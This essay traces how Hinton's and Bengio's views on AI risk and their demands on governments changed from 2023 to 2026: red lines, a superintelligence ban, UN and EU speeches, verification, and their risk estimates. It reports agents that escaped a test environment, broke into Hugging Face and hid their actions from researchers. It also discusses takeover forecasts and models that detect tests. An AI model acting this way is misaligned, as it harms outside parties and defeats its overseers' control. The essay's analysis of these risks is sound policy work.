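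In August 2024 Bengio (2024) defended SB 1047 as a "first step". He would presumably say the same of a weaker law, though that bill included audits and a duty of care. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* makes the argument directly for SB 53, describing it as a way to start with transparency and build up evidence for later rules. Disclosure can also do some good by itself, because it turns a company's public promises into duties that a state can enforce, but this gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

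The evidence so far is mixed on whether a limited first law leads to stronger ones. Illinois required audits only nine months after California passed a law without them, as defenders of disclosure laws would have hoped. But in New York, Hochul used California's weaker law as a model for cutting back the RAISE Act.

The incidents of summer 2026 also showed that disclosure may reveal little. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, six research groups said that the agents had used at least ten other sites that nobody had disclosed. A coalition that included Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, two of SB 1047's sponsors, then wrote to the Senate. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They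 asked for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further.

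## What did they ask of the world's governments?

Hinton and Bengio asked governments to agree on limits that no AI developer may cross, and from October 2025 they also asked for a ban on building superintelligence. By early December 2026 governments had not put such limits into a treaty. The requests came first from small meetings of scientists, then from open letters. In autumn 2026 both men made their case in person, Bengio to the United Nations (UN) Security Council and Hinton to the leaders of the European Union.

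### Meetings with Chinese scientists

Hinton refused to sign the 2023 pause letter mainly because he thought China would not stop. Bengio set out to learn what Chinese scientists would agree to. In October 2023 he convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park in England, with Stuart Russell and two computer scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The participants asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, and asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

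The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of "red lines", which Hinton also signed. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
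- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

These lines are specific enough to argue over, but words such as "unduly" are wide open to interpretation. The first depends on what counts as approval. An engineer who lets an AI system write most of its successor's code has arguably approved the result without reading it. The fourth probably seemed remote to many people in 2024, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

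In Venice that September, the group proposed that national authorities agree on how to respond to an AI emergency. It also called for research into how countries could verify that others keep their promises.

Hinton travelled to Shanghai for the fourth meeting, held from 22 to 25 July 2025. Its statement, which he and Bengio both signed, asked governments to make developers show that a system is safe before deploying it, and to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify. On 26 July, Hinton spoke at the World AI Conference in the same city. He called for research on benevolent AI and compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub as a pet. China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the conference by proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization. The White House had published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race" three days earlier.

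The dialogues resemble the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Pugwash helped prepare for the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests, because the scientists could settle technical questions that diplomats later needed answered. The AI dialogues have shown that eminent Chinese researchers share Bengio's fears and will sign the same text. That weakens the claim that China would never cooperate, but the signatories control neither the Chinese government nor the companies that build China's best models.

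### A deadline for red lines

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with Bengio, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. It urged governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, and to ensure they were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and two former presidents, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia.

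The signatories left governments to choose the red lines and offered only examples, such as handing AI the decision to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and letting it copy itself without human control. This made it easier to collect signatures from people with different worries, but it left governments with the hardest part of the work and fifteen months to do it. On nuclear launches, they could build on the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping.

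The United States responded two days later, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement.

### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025, a month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that governments should not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

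Bengio signed, and so did Hinton, who in 2023 had thought a six-month pause unrealistic. The other signatories came from an unusually wide range of politics and public life, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed from China. The number of signatures passed 100,000 within weeks.

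The statement is clearer about its aim than the pause letter was, and it leaves companies free to keep building AI for medicine or engineering. But a regulator could not apply it as written, because developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. In practice, the ban would have to cover something measurable, such as training runs above a certain size. The first condition is also awkward, because scientists would want evidence before agreeing that superintelligence is safe, and some of the best evidence would come from systems close to the ones the ban forbids. Supporters can answer that people who want to build something so dangerous should first find a way to show that it is safe. The length of the ban would then depend on whether anyone succeeds.

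### Bengio at the Security Council

Bengio briefed the UN Security Council in September 2025, during a general debate on AI. He spoke there again on 23 September 2026, at a meeting convened by France, which held the presidency that month. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The other speakers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in.

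Bengio's speech, published on his website as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, began with the incidents of that summer. He said that AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He said he understood why many people suspected the companies of exaggerating the dangers as a marketing stunt, but that many independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He then rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, and said they could slow down.

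This is only half fair. The companies could slow down together or individually, but one that slowed down alone might lose customers and staff to the others. Bengio seems to have accepted this, since he added that nobody should count on the companies to slow down and then asked for rules that would bind all of them.

He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for example, by terrorists), the concentration of power, and loss of control. He had written about all of them in 2023. He said countries should agree that nobody may develop an AI system that "could cause large-scale harm". Read literally, that might cover models already on sale whose developers could not rule out that they would help someone make biological weapons, so negotiators would need narrower wording. His more specific demands were as follows.

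**Proof of safety.** Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". The deployment requirement resembles the approval of a new medicine, where the maker has the burden of proof. The training requirement is less familiar, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A rough equivalent is the clearance a company needs from the US regulator before it gives a new drug to people, which is based on laboratory and animal studies. An AI developer could likewise present tests of smaller models, its plans for containing the new one during training, and the results at which it would stop. But nobody knows how reliably a small model's behaviour predicts a larger one's, so if the experts took the demand strictly, they might have to refuse every frontier model for years.

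**Licensing.** Bengio renewed his 2023 demand that developers of frontier AI be licensed, as companies are in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. A regulator can withdraw a licence before an accident, whereas a fine comes afterwards.

**Compulsory liability insurance** would give insurers a reason to charge careless AI companies more, because the insurers would have to pay for accidents. Suppose a company has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A fair premium would be $100 million a year, and safeguards that halved the chance would save the company $50 million a year. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to help them estimate the chance, and no insurer could pay for the worst ones. Nuclear power has the same problem. American reactor operators carry about $500 million of private cover per site and share a further pool of roughly $16 billion, and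 the law limits their liability to the total. Insurance would probably make AI companies more careful about moderate accidents, but it would do little to prevent human extinction, because insurers would never have to pay for it.

**Incident reporting.** Developers would have to monitor and report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared international mechanism. This is the least burdensome demand and the easiest to justify. California, New York and the EU already set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and a government has no guarantee of learning about an incident that a company reported elsewhere.

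Bengio ended with a picture he often uses, of a car speeding into dense fog, with his children and grandson beside him.

The General Assembly had asked the UN scientific panel that he co-chairs for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports. His speech was highly prescriptive, and news reports of it introduced him as the panel's co-chair. That makes it easier to dismiss the panel's findings as advocacy.

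### How the Council answered

The heads of the AI companies supported some of this too. Sam Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. He asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing for misuse and loss of control. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He added that rival countries had come together before when faced with a powerful new technology.

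Neither of them is reported to have endorsed licensing or compulsory insurance, which would cost their companies the most. Common testing standards would mainly require other developers to do what OpenAI and Anthropic say they already do. Still, Bengio's opponents could no longer say that the industry thought the danger was imaginary.

Britain was the most receptive of the three governments whose answers mattered most. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were telling the world "in stark terms" that it could not leave preventing disaster to them, and that they were right. Borenstein and Peltz report that he promised to make controlling AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, with the goal of a single set of global standards.

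The United States refused. Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or to "constrain it with new global governance", and instead offered other countries a share in the technology's benefits. The day before, President Trump had said that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology while it tries to win the race with China. The United States is a permanent member of the Council and can veto any binding resolution, so its refusal ruled out binding action there for the time being.

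China's position is less clear. Reuters described Washington and Beijing as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces, and Li Qiang's 2025 proposal puts China on the side of international institutions. That position also suits a country whose best models are behind, because rules that slow everyone down hurt the leader more. Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington for a state visit on the day of the meeting. Beforehand, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. This is much more limited than Bengio's shared reporting system and would cover only two countries, but they are the two that matter most. It also suggests that the United States objects to international bodies and limits on development but may accept exchanging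 information.

Most of Bengio's list doesn't need a treaty. Any government can license developers, make them buy insurance and require reports within its own borders. A treaty would matter because a company might otherwise move, and because governments fear handicapping their own industry. But the United States, which has legal power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had just said no.

### Hinton in Dublin

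Seven weeks later, on 13 November 2026, Hinton spoke to the leaders of the EU's 27 countries in Dublin. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, had written in his invitation that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed" on AI. The leaders had asked for two outside speakers, Hinton and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the agenda as "competitiveness first".

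In *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, Burne (2026) reports Hinton's warning that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI. Hinton wants governments to do something close to what Bengio had asked for in New York. In *Yapay Zeka Kontrolü Üç Yılda Kaybedilebilir*, a Turkish report on the summit, Kalaycı (2026) describes his view that developers should have to show an independent body that a model is safe before anyone uses it, as drug companies do with medicines. Kalaycı gives this as Hinton's general position and does not say that he repeated it to the leaders.

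Two more alarming remarks that circulated that week originated with Paul Christiano and were not Hinton's own forecasts. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. From 9 to 11 November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series that Hinton hosts. He told the audience that for most people in the room "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", as Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

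Hinton took the figure of 18 months from lectures by Christiano, who opened the first by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people who wanted to stop them would be unable to. Before the summit, Hinton said that he had been warning that AI might overtake people within ten years, but had heard at the lectures that it might happen within 18 months, which he found frightening. The Danish newspaper B.T. printed this under a headline in which the Nobel laureate himself warns that AI will kill us in three years (Sanganee, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, 2026). Hinton was passing on another researcher's estimate, and his own was still ten years. He bears some responsibility for the confusion, though, since anyone of his fame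 who repeats a frightening number to journalists can expect it to be attributed to him.

The leaders decided very little about safety. The meeting was informal, and the Irish presidency had promised only "open political discussion and strategic reflection" in its *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*. The leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation to make Europe more competitive in AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of seven very large computing centres and about €30 billion to build them. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said the leaders would come back to AI in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* (Zhao, Zhang and Gao, 2026) counted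 AI investment among the questions the meeting left unresolved. The leaders' firmest decision that day was about who would represent Europe in peace talks on Ukraine.

Hinton's trip achieved little, but the EU was also the audience that least needed persuading, because its AI Act already binds developers. Its leaders were worried about having too few AI companies of their own. Mensch was there to address that worry, and Hinton's warning did nothing to ease it.

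### Could anyone verify an agreement?

Governments would sign a strict agreement only if they could tell whether others were keeping it. Chips are the easiest thing to count. A typical AI chip of 2023 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, would take about 32,000 of them 90 days. A building with that many chips uses tens of megawatts of electricity, and satellites and power companies can spot it. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips, and most are made in Taiwan, so governments could also track where the chips go. Inspectors could visit the buildings, and researchers have proposed adding secure hardware that records how a chip has been used without revealing the model.

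Inspectors could therefore check a limit on the size of training runs, at least for now. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the requirement fell threefold each year, after three years the same model would need a twenty-seventh as much, or about 1,200 chips for 90 days, which would fit in an ordinary data centre. The treaty's threshold would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch more and more data centres used for harmless work.

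Red lines about behaviour are harder to verify than limits on chips. An inspector would need access to the model and a test that the model could not distinguish from ordinary use, and such tests are getting harder to design. A company could also show the inspector one model and use another.

How good the checks need to be depends on what a cheat could win. Suppose a government that secretly breaks the agreement gains G if nobody notices and loses S if others find out, and that they find out with probability d. It does better by complying if

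d × S > (1 − d) × G

If G is nine times S, the chance of detection has to be above 90 per cent to deter cheating. A government that believes superintelligence would give it lasting dominance will think G is enormous, so no realistic inspection would deter it. But if it believes, as Hinton and Bengio do, that nobody could control such a system, G is negative and cheating makes no sense even if it would go undetected. Hinton's hope that rivals will cooperate against an AI takeover depends on this reasoning. The dispute over verification is therefore partly about whether the risk of losing control is real. A government that talks of winning the race is evidently not convinced that it is.

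### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Bengio has compared AI with nuclear weapons since 2023. In his April post that year on slowing down AI, he wrote that countries had regulated nuclear weapons after the Second World War and could reach a similar agreement for AI. The Beijing statement that he and Hinton signed in 2024 says that coordination during the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". At the Security Council, Bengio mentioned only nuclear energy, as an industry that needs licences, while the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the dawn of the atomic age.

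The comparison holds in an important respect. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now, but they still signed agreements because each could check on the other and both feared the same disaster. Each case also involves a scarce material. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, which international inspectors track in quantities as small as a few kilograms.

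Beyond that, the two cases differ, mostly in ways that make AI harder to control. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can send it to another country over the internet, which is impossible with a warhead. Seismographs around the world pick up a nuclear test, but a training run gives off no such signal. Restricting warheads deprived few companies of a profitable product, but an AI model that can look for weaknesses in a bank's defences can also write the bank's software. Biological weapons may be the closer parallel, since small laboratories can make them and most of the equipment has peaceful uses. The treaty that bans them has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

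Arms control could also tolerate a good deal of failure and still work. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026, and a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, including North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Most people would still call nuclear arms control a partial success, because nobody has used the weapons in war since 1945. If Bengio is right about superintelligence, a ban on it would fail completely if nine countries broke it, and might fail completely if even one did.

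International controls may also take longer to negotiate than AI takes to reach human level. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Bengio estimated in 2023 that AI would reach human level within 5 to 20 years.

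## Did their positions harden, soften or change subject?

In late 2026, Hinton asked for much stricter rules than he had in 2023. Bengio had supported milder laws after 2023, but by then he was again asking for roughly what he had wanted that year. Their estimates of the danger changed much less than the rules they asked for. Bengio became far more confident that researchers can build controllable AI, though he doubted that governments would act in time. Hinton shifted some of his attention from what AI can do to how governments should constrain it, but Bengio was already asking the US Senate for licences and audits in July 2023.

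A pessimistic remark may refer to how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come, whether anyone can prevent it, or how strict the rules should be. A person's views on these questions can move in different directions. Someone may become more hopeful after hearing of a promising safety method, yet also expect superintelligence sooner. Another person may call for a ban because companies ignored a milder request, even if their estimate of the risk has not changed.

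### Hinton's estimates

| Date and place | What he was answering | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | How likely AI is to wipe out humanity | "Not inconceivable" |
| May 2023, the Spectator | A request for a probability | No estimate of his own, but 50% as a rule for people who understand very little |
| October 2023, CBS | What path would ensure safety | He could not see one that guaranteed it |
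| June 2024, METR | How large the existential threat is | Above 50% in his own view; 10 to 20% allowing for other people's |
| December 2024, Stockholm | When AI will outsmart people | An even chance of it happening in 4 to 19 years |
| December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | Whether he had changed his estimate of a one in ten chance of catastrophe | "Not really", then 10 to 20% within 30 years |
| August 2025, Ai4 | How people could survive superintelligence, and when human-level AI might arrive | By making it care about them; 5 to 20 years |
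| 9 September 2026, BBC Newsnight | Whether AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years | 10% is not unreasonable, but nobody knows how to estimate it |
| 13 October 2026, the Guardian | The charge that all his predictions had been wrong | He was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific |
| 3 November 2026, the Guardian | What AI will do to society | A major accident this year or next, though people are probably still in control |
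| 20 November 2026, Channel 4 | Whether AI could exterminate mankind | "A significant chance" |

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent became famous after a BBC radio interview in December 2024. The programme's guest editor, the former British minister Sajid Javid, remarked that the estimate was going up, and Hinton replied, "If anything." But he had given the same range six months earlier, in a question session with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. He said then that he personally thought the risk was above 50 per cent, and that he gave the lower range to take account of what other people thought.

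Deferring to colleagues is reasonable, but it makes Hinton's public estimate a poor guide to whether he has changed his mind. Suppose his own estimate was 50 per cent, his colleagues' average was 1 per cent, and he announced 15 per cent. He would be giving his own view a weight of about 29 per cent, and the announced figure could change even if only his colleagues had changed their minds.

Hinton's Newsnight answer may have been more alarming than his old estimate, though it sounds similar. The presenter had asked about an Anthropic safety researcher's view that AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Hinton broadly agreed, and thought that saying 1 per cent would be silly. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes a BBC report that attributes the researcher's view to Evan Hubinger, while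 ifeng's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes it to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic.

Hinton's earlier estimate of 10 to 20 per cent over thirty years would mean about 3.5 to 7 per cent over ten if the risk were the same every year. A 10 per cent risk within ten years would be up to three times as high. But the risk is unlikely to be constant, since most of it would come after superintelligence arrived, and it is unclear whether Hinton accepted the ten-year limit or only the percentage. In November he told Channel 4 that there was "a significant chance" of extermination, the same words he had used about the danger in May 2023.

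Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked these estimates in September 2026. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10 to 20 per cent was "not grounded on science". *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also called predictions of AI doom "hurtful". Huang is right that no scientific method produced the figure, as Hinton had admitted on Newsnight two weeks earlier.

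Hinton replied that nobody would get on a bus that had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The reply works fairly well because few people would board at 2 per cent either, so the decision doesn't depend on the exact figure. But a passenger can take the next bus, whereas people who did without advanced AI would lose the medical treatments it might have produced, so how much to give up depends on whether the risk is 10 per cent or one in a million.

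### Have his dates moved?

In calendar years, Hinton's earliest date for AI surpassing people has barely moved in three and a half years, while his latest date has come forward by several years. In May 2023 he told Allyn that it might happen in "maybe only five years", which would be 2028. His estimate in Stockholm in December 2024 was 2028 to 2043. At Ai4 he went back to 5 to 20 years, which by then meant 2030 to 2045. On Newsnight he said it might be ten years or less, so by 2036. A month later he told the Guardian that "we only have a couple of years to adapt", which implies about 2028 again.

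The ifeng report presents the ten years as the time until a catastrophe. Hinton probably meant the time until AI surpasses people, because he said his estimate used to be 30 to 50 years, which was his old estimate for machines more intelligent than people. Superintelligence could arrive without a catastrophe, or cause one only much later.

Some of his other deadlines are for events other than superintelligence. According to Ma, he told reporters in September that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures. In November he predicted a serious accident within about a year. A reader who saw all these figures within two months could easily conclude that he now expected the end of the world in one year instead of ten.

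### More hope, and stricter demands

In 2023 Hinton had no solution to offer. He was more hopeful in August 2025 because he could describe a good outcome. He proposed building AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her child, although nobody knew how to do it.

By late 2026 he thought that avoiding disaster depended on how hard people tried. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that he told CNN in September that a "kill switch" would not work in the long run. According to Sina's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), a Chinese translation of the Guardian interview of 3 November, he felt that people were still in control and could probably avoid disaster, but only with an enormous effort, which he thought they might well make. He said on Channel 4 that people could still do many things to prevent extermination but were not trying nearly hard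 enough.

Hinton's demands changed more than his hopes. In May 2023 he told Lazarus, "I don't think there's any chance whatsoever of getting a pause." In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview for the New Yorker Radio Hour, he said it was "far too late" to stop AI. By September 2026 he had joined calls to slow it down (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). Several leading companies also supported a slowdown, which Hinton thought was better than nothing but not good enough. He wanted independent evaluators to test the models.

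In the November interview he asked for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. A company would have to give it strong statistical evidence that a model's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing the model. He cited thalidomide, a drug from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects, as the reason not to let companies sell a product first and face lawsuits afterwards.

Statistical evidence is more useful for common harms than for rare disasters. If a company runs a model through n independent trials and sees no disaster, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance per trial is below about 3/n. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million trials similar to real use. A model can also detect some tests, and customers may connect it to tools that the company never tried. An agency could still require good evidence about flattery, bias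 or help with hacking. It would have to judge the risk of extinction from arguments about how the system works, which nobody can yet make with confidence.

Hinton sometimes describes his demands in milder terms. In September he told the Atlantic that regulation should act like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and that it was not meant to stop people developing things or getting rich, Ma reports. Yet eleven months earlier he had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, and in November *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly. He could consistently want to steer ordinary AI and brake superintelligence, but he has not explained where steering should give way to braking.

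On 13 October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in a narrower request. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing models that can hack, and to record when containment fails. Governments would find this much easier to accept than a ban.

### Bengio's estimates

| Date and place | What he was answering | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, his blog | An imagined sceptic's question about the probability of disaster | A formula without a number |
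| July 2023, ABC (Australia) | What he thought the probability was | About 20% |
| 25 July 2023, US Senate | What principles should guide AI regulation | Human-level AI could be years or decades away; licences, audits and liability |
| August 2023, his blog | When AI will reach human level | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |
| October 2025, Wall Street Journal | How seriously to take a small risk of extinction | Even 1% is unacceptable |
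| January 2026, Fortune | How his outlook had changed | His optimism had risen "by a big margin" |
| 16 September 2026, AFP | Fears about AI after company staff resigned with warnings | "We're losing control" |
| September 2026, UN side event | What makes AI dangerous | "Uncontrolled autonomy", though alignment is solvable |
| 8 October 2026, Transformer | What staff at the leading companies should do | Leave if they truly put safety first; he had "never been more confident" of a path to controllable AI |

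Bengio gave no probability on his blog in the summer of 2023, but he gave Australia's public broadcaster a figure of 20 per cent. He put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 50 per cent, the chance that AI itself, or people using it, would attack humanity on a large scale at somewhere above 50 per cent, and the chance that defences would hold at about 50 per cent. These are the same steps as in his June formula. They give 20 per cent if the chance of an attack is about 80 per cent, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

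Bengio later relied much less on such estimates. In 2025 he argued that extinction is so bad that even a 1 per cent chance is unacceptable. He went further in October 2026 in an essay for the newsletter Transformer, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, writing that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" (Bengio, 2026). This is a stricter standard for judging risk, but it doesn't mean he thinks the risk has grown.

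Taken literally, the newer standard is impossible to meet, because no laboratory can reduce the risk to zero. Even LawZero's own theorem only puts an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous system. Bengio may have meant that companies have no right to impose any avoidable risk of catastrophe on everybody else, which is easier to defend, but a regulator would still have to set a numerical limit on that risk.

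Bengio gave fewer dates than Hinton. In his August 2023 post, he gave a range of 2028 to 2043 for human-level AI. In the Wall Street Journal interview, he said major risks might be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035, but wanted people to prepare for them to come sooner. Because the two estimates are about different things, they don't show whether his expectations changed.

### Optimistic and alarmed at once

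Between January and October 2026, Bengio seemed to go from optimism to alarm and back. In January he told Fortune that three years earlier he had seen no way to solve the problem, but that his work at LawZero had since convinced him that AI without hidden goals was possible. In September AFP (2026) quoted him as saying, "We're losing control". Three weeks later he said he had never been more confident about the path to controllable AI.

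These statements are compatible. He had become more hopeful about the science but was still pessimistic about the politics. In January and October he was discussing whether people can build controllable AI, and in September what was happening to the systems they had already built. His October essay makes both points. He wrote that he did not expect enough government regulation in time, and that neither the United States, China nor any of the companies was prepared to build AI safely.

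Bengio has some reason to be more confident. In 2023 he had only the outline of an idea, and by July 2026 LawZero had published a detailed design and a theorem. But it had not published experiments, and his confidence is not independent evidence that the design works. The October essay was also a recruitment appeal, which said that LawZero needed time and people. He admitted in it that he had once fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he had to believe to continue the work he loved. Someone devoted to a proposed solution could fall into the same trap.

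Bengio's demands were milder in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023 or 2026. Most of what he asked of the Security Council in September 2026, including licensing and proof of safety, was already on his blog in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 he was supporting particular American bills, so his requests then probably reflected what he thought could pass.

Asking people to leave their jobs was new. He acknowledged in the essay that staff at the leading companies have information and resources outsiders lack. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. In 2023 he had mostly asked governments and companies to change, but by October 2026 he had lost confidence in both and was appealing to individual researchers.

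### The July incidents as evidence

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also hid their actions from the researchers.

Hinton used this to answer people who thought his fears were fanciful. According to Constantin, he told the Guardian in October that rogue agents communicating with one another had seemed like science fiction only a few years earlier, "and it's all happened". In November he compared the attack to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he saw as a warning. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he added, as quoted in Landymore (2026), *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*.

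Hinton's examples were an AI-powered attack on electricity generation that causes widespread power shortages and an event that shuts down the financial system for a week, rather than a nuclear accident. He thought the world could recover from either, and that the shock would make world leaders other than Trump take notice. Nothing on that scale had happened by early December. The forecast is more useful than his probability of extinction because it will be proved right or wrong by the end of 2027. But even if it comes true, it might not support his warning about loss of control, because criminals using AI to attack a power station would be a case of misuse.

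Bengio told a meeting of diplomats and researchers at UN headquarters that September that serious danger requires three conditions, much the same as those in the International AI Safety Report: a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets the AI act. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a Manila Times account of the meeting, quotes him saying that the agents were "going after goals that we didn't choose", often against instructions, "as we've seen last summer". The July attack met all three conditions to some degree, since the agents reached a real company's systems and not just a test environment.

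The incident is stronger evidence for Bengio's claim about disobedient agents than for Hinton's about extinction. According to Ma, Hinton noted that people had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw. Hacking was therefore close to their assigned task, but the agents chose to attack an outside company and deceive the researchers. That is good evidence that current agents will sometimes ignore limits to complete a task, but weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to take power permanently. Bengio's phrase "losing control" is also a strong description of this incident, since OpenAI could still stop its agents. The phrase fits a trend better, and OpenAI did disclose further hacks in September, some of them after it had added safeguards, which suggests there is one.

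### From what AI can do to how to govern it

The table compares what the two men said in similar settings in 2023 and 2026, to test whether they changed subject. For Bengio, it uses his opening statement to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 and his remarks at the UN in September 2026. For Hinton, it uses his interviews from May to October 2023 and the two he gave in November 2026. Each main claim counts once, however often he repeated it. A capability claim concerns what AI can do or soon will, a risk claim concerns the harm it might cause, and a governance claim concerns what should constrain AI and its developers. Requests for safety research count as governance. One reader judged which category each claim belonged to, and the sample is small.

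| | Capability | Risk | Governance | Share on governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Senate, July 2023 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 54% |
| Bengio, Security Council, September 2026 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 60% |
| Bengio, UN side event, September 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Hinton, interviews, May to October 2023 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 27% |
| Hinton, interviews, November 2026 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 50% |

#### Bengio's testimony

Bengio told the senators that people found it hard to tell ChatGPT from a human being, and that AI might reach human level within years or decades. He named discrimination, disinformation, malicious use and loss of control as dangers. Most of the statement was about what governments should do. He asked them to:

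- limit who has access to powerful systems;
- license developers and give them standard duties to assess and reduce harm;
- allow independent audits;
- restrict systems whose risks are unacceptable;
- use liability to encourage safety;
- spend at least as much on safety as the world spends on making AI more capable;
- set up secure laboratories, under the supervision of several countries, to develop defences against rogue AI.

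He was therefore already asking for regulation in 2023, in more detail than most politicians. At the Security Council he made about as many demands, and many of them were similar. His only claim about capabilities was that agents had done things that would be crimes for a person, and the three risks he named were misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He said that companies could slow down, that countries should agree to prohibit AI that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to prove safety, hold licences, carry insurance and report incidents. Insurance and incident reporting were the main additions to his Senate list. He no longer listed discrimination as a risk, and he had added concentration of power, which he had discussed on his blog in 2023.

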